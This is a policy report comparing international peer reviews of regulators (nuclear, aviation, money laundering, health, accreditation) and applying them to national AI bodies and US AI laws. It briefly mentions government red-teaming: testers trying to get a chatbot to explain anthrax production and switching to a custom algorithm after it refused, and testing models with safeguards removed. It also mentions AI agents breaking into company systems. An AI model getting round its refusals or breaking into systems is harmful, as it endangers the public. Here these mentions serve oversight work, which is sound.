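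Countries also have reasons to decline or postpone a review. Besides the burden of preparation, Gavrilas lists "reputational risk" among the effects that are hard to quantify. A critical report could embarrass a regulator that calls itself the best in the world, though declining a review could also hurt its standing. Wright wanted the three-year delay so that the commission could finish introducing new processes. This is reasonable, because reviewers would otherwise examine procedures that were about to change, but a regulator that is always reforming could use the same argument indefinitely.

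### Who pays

The host pays the team's travel costs and contributes a lot of staff time. Gavrilas found that the American options differed most in the cost of the self-assessment and other preparation, but her estimates are in an enclosure marked for internal use. As a rough illustration, if flights and two weeks' accommodation cost $7,000 per person, travel for a team of 20 would cost $140,000. A rich country might spend about that much on one experienced specialist for a year. Preparing for a full review occupies many people for months, so the staff time probably costs more than the travel.

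The EU shares the cost of missions to its members. It has co-funded the IRRS through agreements with the IAEA covering 2011 to 2015, 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2023. The money also helped pay for revised guidelines, courses for reviewers and a shorter self-assessment questionnaire, which benefit hosts outside Europe too. The legal duty in the EU has therefore helped maintain a service that other countries use voluntarily.

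Money was also an obstacle to the 2011 proposals. Only about 10 per cent of the IAEA's regular budget went to safety and security at the time, and conference participants said this would have to grow significantly. Shields (2011), in *U.N. Atom Chief Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*, reported that Amano called for new sources of funding and suggested that plant operators could help pay for reviews. Operators can afford it, but a regulator's reviewers should not depend on money from the companies it regulates unless somebody else controls how it is spent.

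### Who decides on publication

The IAEA encourages hosts to publish their reports "in the interest of openness" but has no authority to publish them on its own initiative. Its web page on the service links to the public reports but does not give a total.

In 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, wanted every report to go to all member states, while others at the conference wanted the reports made public as well. Sharing a report only among governments would let foreign regulators learn from it and press the host about neglected findings, but citizens, journalists and researchers would not see it. EU law requires countries to share the results of their ten-year reviews with other EU governments, but it requires publication only for reviews of single topics.

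Several governments publish their review reports even though they don't have to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put the reports from both its missions on its website, and Japan has also published its reports. Britain has published its reports together with the government's response, so readers can see which advice ministers accepted and where they made no commitment.

Hosts that expect a favourable report have more reason to publish it, so the public reports may make nuclear regulation as a whole look better than it is. Reviewers may also write less bluntly when they expect publication, because the host comments on their draft and will care more about the wording if voters will read it. Some loss of bluntness is probably worth accepting, because outsiders need a public report to check a review against later events, as they did with Japan's 2007 review.

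## How do other international reviews of national authorities compare?

A government can decline an IRRS mission, ignore its advice or keep the report private. Other international reviews leave governments less freedom. Nearly every country has had an aviation safety audit, which ends in a published score. A country that does poorly in a review of its money laundering controls can be put on a public list that banks consult. Health reviews are voluntary but give scores. Bodies that accredit laboratories must pass a peer evaluation before other countries rely on their work.

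### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes safety standards for international flights and depends on each state to enforce them. Its first assessments of states were voluntary, and it kept the results strictly confidential (Blumenkron, 2009, *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization*). In January 1999, ICAO replaced them with regular, mandatory audits because of widespread concern about weak national oversight. According to ICAO, it had audited 187 of its 193 member states by January 2025, and those 187 oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The six it had not audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

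The auditors examine the national aviation authority and do not audit airlines. They work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, from legislation to accident investigation. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. An auditor marks each question that applies to the country as satisfactory or not satisfactory, and the score follows from a simple formula:

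Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 480 of 700 applicable questions scores just under 69 per cent, which is also the world average. Every question has the same weight, so a gap in airline inspection can lower the score by no more than a gap in record-keeping does. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

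In an ICAO audit, the state has to prove that it complies. If auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, they issue a finding, and ICAO closes it only after verifying that the state has resolved every deficiency. IRRS teams, by contrast, can close a finding if they are confident that the host will finish the work.

States can ask for a delay, and ICAO postponed ten audits and other activities at their request between 2022 and 2024. But each state has signed a memorandum obliging it to answer ICAO's written requests for information. If it does not reply fully and on time, ICAO can issue a finding for that reason alone.

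Between 2005 and 2010 every ICAO member had to host at least one audit. Donoghue (2010) pointed out in *A New Approach* that this was expensive and gave all countries equal attention, whatever their problems. Since 2013 ICAO has chosen which countries to visit based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress on known deficiencies. The IAEA cannot choose where to send its IRRS teams in this way.

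### How the aviation results became public

States agreed to publication in stages. At first only the audited state saw its full report, then all governments could read it on a secure website, and in March 2008 ICAO began putting results on its public site. By the middle of that year every audited state had agreed to publish something. *Going Public Again* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reported that most released a one-page chart instead of the full report. States could also choose which of two audit cycles' results to publish, and Blumenkron notes that they generally picked the more flattering one. Today anyone can compare countries' scores by subject in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

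The most serious result of an ICAO audit is a "significant safety concern". ICAO declares one when a state lets an airline or other licence holder operate below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. It gives the technical details to all member states. ICAO cannot ground an airline itself, but other governments can restrict flights into their territory. The United States assesses foreign aviation authorities under its own programme, and the European Union keeps a list of banned airlines.

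Blumenkron warned that a state could use a published audit report as proof of another country's non-compliance and cause that country serious economic damage. ICAO's assembly had prohibited using audit information for anything except safety. Such a rule is hard to enforce, because a government that wants to protect its own airlines from competition can always say it is acting for safety.

### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

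The average score among 159 states rose slowly, from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. ICAO also breaks the scores down into eight elements of oversight. Scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points on the five elements that a state must set up (laws, regulations, an organisation, qualified staff and technical guidance). They rose by an average of only 3.7 points on the three that cover what the authority then does (licensing operators, monitoring them and making sure that safety problems get fixed).

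In Western and Central Africa the score for aviation law reached 83 per cent, while the score for resolving safety problems was still 36 per cent. States may find it easier to pass a law than to run an inspectorate. The method could also explain part of the difference, because ICAO can often verify a new law from documents but has to send a team to verify changes in practice.

ICAO compared successive audits of the same states and found that 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that the audits work, but it had no comparison group, and 39 declines out of 89 is a lot for a programme meant to improve oversight. Some authorities may have deteriorated, for instance by losing experienced inspectors, but new questions and different auditors could also account for some of the change in both directions.

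Several analyses link audit scores to accidents. AeroSafety World (2007) reported that ICAO had found a correlation between weak oversight and accident rates by region, and a later ICAO report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation makes a similar claim about audit scores. Comparing regions provides weak evidence because there are so few, and regions with weak oversight also tend to be poorer.

*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) compared individual countries and found that those complying with more of the standards had lower fatality rates. This relationship was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. A later paper of the same name (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of uncommon events. It again found a relationship between compliance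 and fatalities, but fatality rates were also associated with a country's GDP and population.

In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found better safety records where law enforcement was stronger, legal regulation was stricter and air transport infrastructure was better. A well-run state is likely to have all of these as well as a high audit score. The score may therefore indicate which countries are safer to fly in, even if the audit did little to make them safer.

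ICAO has also compared the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number expected if the best accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. It acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed to the improvement, so the comparison can't show how much the audits helped. A year or two of accident figures can't show this either. Accidents rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024 but were still below the 2019 level, according to Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*.

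Comparing states audited early with similar states audited later would be a better test, as it would for IRRS missions. But there were only ten fatal accidents worldwide in 2024, so even this comparison would detect only a large effect.

The audits have at least produced a detailed record of where oversight is weak. In 2007 AeroSafety World quoted ICAO's finding that 68 per cent of audited states had no formal programme for checking that airlines followed the rules. In its latest report, ICAO says that 45 per cent have not finished putting a comprehensive programme in place. The two figures use different wording and cover different sets of states, so they show the direction of change better than its size. ICAO also found a staffing problem similar to the one in the British nuclear reviews, with 45 per cent of states not ensuring that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can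 recruit and keep enough qualified staff. It names high pay in industry as one reason.

### Money laundering and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Officials from other countries, supported by FATF staff, carry out what it calls mutual evaluations. Regional bodies modelled on the FATF use the same method, as do the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. This network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Countries agree to be evaluated when they join, according to FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026).

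An FATF evaluation covers the whole national system, including banking supervisors, police and prosecutors. Evaluators rate a country's technical compliance, meaning whether it has the laws and powers that the FATF's 40 Recommendations call for. They also rate its effectiveness in 11 areas, such as whether investigators pursue money laundering and courts confiscate the proceeds. The FATF publishes the reports and ratings.

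Earlier rounds of FATF evaluations took ten years on average, but the round that began in 2024 is due to take six. Under the procedures in FATF (2022), a country has three years after its evaluation to address its deficiencies. If it fails, a range of measures follows automatically, and the FATF may raise its concerns publicly.

The FATF can also put countries with serious deficiencies on one of two lists. Those on the "grey list" have committed to an action plan with deadlines and are under increased monitoring (FATF's *grey list*, 2026). The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and extra checks to business with Myanmar.

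*FATF Plenary June 2026* (Sanction Scanner, 2026) counts 22 jurisdictions on the grey list after the June 2026 meeting. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the list and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Bulgaria, an EU member, and Monaco, which is very rich, had both been listed, so neither EU membership nor wealth protects a country from listing.

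The FATF does not impose fines and relies on governments and banks to react. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on each listed country when reviewing their policies. The European Commission must identify high-risk countries outside the EU. A bank that has to make more checks on every payment from a listed country may decide the business is no longer worthwhile.

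Collin, Cook and Soramäki measured this effect in 2016 using records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a country went on the grey list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP in a sample of 89 emerging and developing countries.

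The two estimates measure different things, but the effect of listing is hard to isolate in both. A country is often listed when its institutions are weak or its politics are unstable, and either could deter investors even without a listing. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, but such methods cannot rule out influences missing from the data.

### Laws change faster than practice

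Listing seems to change laws. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were significantly more likely than unlisted ones to make terrorist financing a crime in the form the FATF required. The effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets, which supports the idea that governments were reacting to the financial cost as well as to embarrassment.

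Countries have improved their laws more than their practice. In a 2022 stocktake, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but acknowledged that many still had great difficulty in practice, for example in prosecuting large cross-border cases or preventing criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association says modern laws have not kept African countries off the grey list because evaluators now look for sustained investigations, prosecutions and confiscations.

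The FATF has tried to counter box-ticking by giving results more weight in the current round and by sending a team to a listed country before removing it from the list. These changes make it harder for a government to get off the list by passing laws alone. They could still encourage other kinds of superficial compliance, such as prosecuting more minor cases to improve the statistics without tackling large-scale laundering.

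Listing can also harm people who have no influence over financial supervision, such as families that depend on money from relatives abroad. The FATF has revised its listing process to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system and to support countries with little capacity.

### Health reviews and the pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed how poorly some countries could detect and contain an outbreak. Like an IRRS mission, the evaluation is voluntary and starts with a self-assessment. Experts from other countries and international organisations then visit for about a week. They compare the country's arrangements with the capacities that states agreed to develop under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease.

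The main difference from the IRRS is that the country receives scores. The review covers 19 subjects, including laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response, and scores each indicator from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The visitors and their hosts discuss the evidence and agree on the scores. More than a hundred countries have taken part, and WHO usually publishes the report. Low scores bring no penalty. They are supposed to lead to a national action plan, and they may help a poor country persuade donors to fund it, which gives its officials a reason to admit weaknesses.

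In 2020, Haider and colleagues tested whether the evaluation scores predicted how countries fared against COVID-19. They compared the scores with how soon countries detected their first case and how many deaths per million they had reported by 1 July that year. They also tested the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by researchers outside government. Neither measure predicted well how fast countries detected the virus. Countries with higher evaluation scores tended to report more deaths per million, though the correlation was weak (0.37).

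High scores are very unlikely to have caused deaths. Countries with good health systems recorded deaths more completely and tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of the disease. In the same study, the share of people aged 65 or over strongly predicted reported deaths.

A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, dealt with some of these problems. It covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, estimated infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted for age and other factors. Preparedness scores still had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Greater trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates.

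Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include many that countries failed to attribute to the virus. After they adjusted for age structure and national income, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower excess mortality. They did not test the WHO evaluation, although Haider and colleagues had found it closely correlated with the index (0.82).

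The disagreement comes largely from the choice of outcome and adjustments, and it may never be fully resolved because many countries' death records are incomplete. A review can establish that a country has laboratories and an emergency plan, but it is much harder to score whether political leaders will use them in time and whether people will follow their advice. The United States received high marks in its 2016 evaluation and came first in the 2019 index, yet more than a million Americans died of COVID-19.

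### Accreditation bodies that evaluate one another

An accreditation body checks whether laboratories are competent to carry out particular tests, such as measuring pesticide residues in food. Most countries have one main accreditation body. An importer abroad who sees its mark on a test report needs to know whether the body itself is competent, which peer evaluation is meant to establish. In 2000, accreditation bodies from dozens of countries signed an arrangement under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation to accept each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

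To join, a body must pass an evaluation by staff of other accreditation bodies, usually organised by a regional association. The evaluators apply ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies. They read files, interview staff and accompany the body's assessors when they examine a laboratory, much as IRRS reviewers accompany nuclear inspectors. A committee of existing members then decides whether to admit the body and for which kinds of work, such as testing or calibration. Evaluators return at least every four years.

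The arrangement itself is voluntary, but staying out is costly for exporters because their customers may insist on repeating every test. EU law, however, requires each member state's accreditation body to undergo peer evaluation. The list of recognised bodies is public, while the detailed reports are generally not published, though EU law requires the outcome to be. A body that performs badly must correct the faults and may face an early return visit. If it fails to improve, the other members can suspend or remove it, and the laboratories it accredits then lose automatic acceptance abroad.

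There is far less outside research on this scheme than on the other three, and it would be hard to study. Almost every large economy takes part, so there are few suitable countries for comparison, and laboratories' errors seldom become public. Members may also hesitate to expel anyone, because they share an interest in keeping the network large and each will be evaluated by colleagues from the others.

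Even so, accreditation is closer to the work of an AI evaluation body than the other schemes are, because one country's authorities have to decide whether to rely on tests done in another. If a body gets a poor result, others stop relying on its tests, but only for the kinds of work in which it fell short. This consequence is direct and proportionate, and it requires no blacklist.

### What scores and sanctions gain, and what they cost

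| Review | Reviewers | Yardstick | Can a country refuse? | What is public | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRRS mission | Foreign nuclear regulators | IAEA safety standards | Yes, outside the EU | The report, if the host agrees; no score | Advice and an optional follow-up |
| Aviation audit | ICAO auditors | ICAO standards | No, but it can ask for a delay | Percentage scores | Corrective action; other states may restrict flights |
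| FATF mutual evaluation | Officials from other countries | 40 Recommendations and 11 effectiveness areas | Not if it is a member | Report, ratings and lists | Deadlines, possible listing, extra checks by banks |
| Joint External Evaluation | Foreign and international health experts | Capacities under the International Health Regulations | Yes | Usually the report, with scores from 1 to 5 | An action plan and perhaps donor money |
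| Accreditation peer evaluation | Staff of other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 | Yes, outside the EU | The list of recognised bodies | Suspension or loss of recognition |

Scores and sanctions are most useful for getting the attention of people outside the regulator. The British government could answer repeated IRRS findings about staff shortages without announcing any measures. A finance minister who expects a listing to reduce foreign investment has a much stronger reason to provide the money. Scores also let outsiders follow a country's progress, and ICAO's near-universal coverage means a country with a weak authority cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to invite reviewers.

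The main drawback of scoring is likely to be that hosts become less candid. If Australia's nuclear regulators had admitted their staff shortages in a scored audit, they would have lowered the country's mark, and under the FATF a similar admission could contribute to a listing. Officials would have good reason to answer only the question asked and to have a lawyer check the answer. No study has measured how candid hosts are under each scheme, so this is an inference from their incentives. Some incentives may instead encourage candour, since the prospect of donor money for health can give countries a reason to disclose weaknesses.

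There is better evidence of box-ticking. Aviation scores have risen faster for rules and organisations than for enforcement, and the FATF found more progress in laws than in results. But unscored reviews have a similar problem, as Britain's policy statement on nuclear and radiation safety showed. Penalties probably make governments rush to produce whatever reviewers can verify most easily, and reviewers can counter this only by checking how authorities do their work.

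Any mistake the reviewers make also carries over into a score, where it looks more precise. On an ICAO-style questionnaire, the 2007 team's verdict on the independence of Japan's nuclear regulator would have counted as satisfactory and raised the country's percentage score. The unreviewed tsunami measures at Fukushima Daiichi would have lowered that score only if a question had led an auditor to look for them.

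## Which national AI bodies could be reviewed, and what powers do they have?

Nuclear regulators do much the same job everywhere, but national AI bodies have different jobs. Some test advanced models but have no authority over the companies that develop them. A few can demand information and impose fines. Others mainly write guidance or coordinate the work of ministries and universities.

The first three of these bodies, in Britain, the United States and Japan, date from late 2023 and early 2024. In an October 2024 survey, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described them as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. The British and American bodies have since changed their names, but none of the three has gained regulatory powers.

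### Testing institutes without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament sets out its duties, so a minister could change them without Parliament's approval. The institute reports on its website that it has funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion.

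Companies let the UK AI Security Institute test leading models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The institute can tell a company about any weakness it finds, but it cannot order a fix or delay a release.

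The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

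CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The same story reports that the centre stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. By early December, NIST was inviting comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task, but the draft is guidance on method and doesn't include results for any particular model.

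CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that the May agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions helps CAISI learn what a model could do if someone got around its refusals of dangerous requests.

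The centre can assess models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission. In 2026 it published assessments of two such Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The centre's legal position is as weak as the British institute's. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). South Korea's institute is better protected because it has a basis in the AI law that took effect there in January 2026.

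### Regulators with powers

The EU AI Office is the AI body most like a nuclear regulator. The European Commission created it in 2024 inside its department for digital policy, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act, which has let the Commission enforce rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

The strictest of these rules apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for developers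 of general-purpose models go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU does not license models, however, so a developer can release one without the office's approval. The office's enforcement powers are also new, so reviewers in early 2027 could read its procedures but would probably find few completed cases to check them against.

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also controls online content. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the agency. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. These requirements are closer to licensing than anything in the EU. But the assessments deal largely with a model's output, including on politics, so they overlap only partly with British or American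 tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking.

### Guidance and coordination offices

Since 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute has been part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government planned to double that number. It takes part in international tests, but much of its work is coordinating among ministries and writing guidance for industry. For example, it has published guidance for senior managers, cybersecurity teams and policymakers on responding to AI incidents. Companies do not have to follow it, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties.

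India, a lower-middle-income country, announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The ministry for electronics and information technology coordinates the universities and other partners that do the institute's research, and there is no central laboratory. India's national AI programme set aside 204.6 million rupees (about $2.4 million), or 0.2 per cent of its budget, for all its work on safe and trusted AI over five years.

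The China AI Safety and Development Association is presented by its founders as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It dates from February 2025 and links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no authority over developers, so a foreign team that reviewed only the association would meet many of China's leading safety researchers but nobody who could stop a product.

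| Body | Legal basis | Resources | Access to models | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | £66 million a year, 100+ technical staff | Voluntary, including before release | None |
| US CAISSI | Part of NIST | $10 million a year | Voluntary, including before release | None |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | 125+ staff (2025) | Can require it | Information, restrictions, fines |
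| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules of 2023 and wider internet law | No separate figure for AI | Assessment before public launch | Can refuse registration and penalise |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public agency | About 30 staff (2025) | Voluntary | None |
| India AI Safety Institute | Government programme | Share of $2.4 million over five years | Voluntary | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Association of existing bodies | No known budget | Through its members | None |

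### Which IRRS modules would apply?

A review of the EU AI Office could use most of the IRRS modules, but in a review of the British institute there would be nothing to assess under several of the modules on a regulator's daily work.

| Module | Testing institute | Regulator | Guidance or coordination office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Government, international work, organisation, management | Applies | Applies | Applies |
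| 5. Authorisation | Nothing to review | Registration in China; only notification in the EU | Nothing to review |
| 6. Review and assessment | Main subject: the quality of its tests | Applies | Applies only if it tests models |
| 7. Inspection | Nothing to review | Demands for documents and access | Nothing to review |
| 8. Enforcement | Nothing to review | Orders and penalties | Nothing to review |
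| 9. Regulations and guides | Voluntary guidance only | Applies | Main subject, though the guidance is voluntary |
| 10. Emergency preparedness | Its advice to government in an incident | Its handling of incident reports | Its guidance to others |
| 11. Interface with security | Protection of secret test material and unreleased models | The same, plus company documents | Applies if it holds such material |

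Module 12, on new nuclear power programmes, could become a module for countries that are setting up their first AI body.

The IAEA requires a government to have a nuclear regulator that can license and enforce, so a review team that found neither power would write a recommendation to the government. Governments have not agreed on a comparable requirement for AI. Reviewers could therefore find the British institute excellent at everything it does without having to mention that no British body can stop the release of a dangerous model.

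For every empty module, the report could name the body that has the power, or state that none does. This would work best if the government hosted the review, not the institute alone. The IAEA already reviews national systems that way. In China, such a review would cover both the association and the Cyberspace Administration.

### Who oversees AI developers in the United States?

The United States would be the hardest country to review, because states have most of the legal powers while federal agencies do the testing.

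California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

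New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state's financial regulator runs the office in charge of the law. The Illinois law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

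A company that operates in all three states will therefore deal with different authorities and reporting deadlines. An AI review of the United States might well begin, as the IAEA's review of Australia did, by recommending consistent protection across the country. None of the three laws requires a licence, so reviewers would again have nothing to assess under the authorisation module.

At the federal level, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a benchmark and set a threshold. A participating developer whose model reaches that threshold is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's first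 release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Foreign reviewers who visited only CAISI would miss this part of the system, and they could not compare it with any published American rule.

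The administration has also relied on promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment is only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire external safety auditors, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These auditors will look at companies, so their work can't replace a review of the public bodies. But if a future regulator relies on their reports, its reviewers will have to ask how the regulator checks the auditors' work.

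### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
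| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

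The MONITOR Act would create a licensing process that reviewers could examine under IRRS module 5. The SAFE AI Act would create an inspection process they could examine, because its evaluators would work inside companies much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors work at power plants. The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. No IRRS module covers such a power, because nuclear regulators license particular reactors and do not control the pace of reactor research.

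Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, private organisations would do the testing. A review of the regulator would have to cover how it chooses these organisations, whether its staff know enough to notice results that look wrong, and what it does about them.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months, or around September 2028 if it became law in March 2027. Those 18 months would be a good time for an early review of the new American regulator, while its weaknesses were still easy to correct.

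### Ministries that promote AI

Hardly any of these bodies would easily pass a test of effective independence. The British institute's parent department is also responsible for growing the AI industry. The EU AI Office has units for safety and for compliance, but it also has units that promote innovation and robotics. India's institute belongs to the same programme that subsidises computing for AI companies. The agency that houses the Japanese institute answers to the ministry that housed NISA, the country's nuclear regulator, before the Fukushima accident.

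CAISSI's tasks include promotion. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. Unlike the law that applied to NISA, the centre's published list of tasks does not put safety ahead of promotion.

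Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot yet judge the effect because the arrangement is informal, the former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

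President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If such a group acts on test results, the testers can have influence without powers of their own, but they need to be able to give it unwelcome results.

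A nuclear regulator's superiors may put political pressure on it to approve a licence. A testing institute has no licence to grant, so pressure would concern which models it tests, how it words the results and whether it publishes them. A statute guaranteeing independent licensing decisions would not prevent this. An institute could protect itself better by setting a publication policy before it begins a test.

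In the classified American tests, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under government contract and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would make the process longer, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

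### Staff and partners from industry

The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

An institute has good reason to hire such people. Few experts outside the companies have built the most advanced models, and an institute without that expertise might run poor tests or misread the results. Public bodies that cannot compete for specialists end up short of them, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive did with radiation inspectors. An adviser with access to the prime minister can also pass on a warning quickly.

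Staff who hope to return to an AI company, or whose friends still work there, may give it the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this has ever made a test result more favourable. Reviewers could look at where staff go when they leave, whether they are allowed to hold shares in AI companies, and whether anyone tests a former employer's models. Refusing to hire from industry would be a worse solution, since the institutes would lose much of their expertise.

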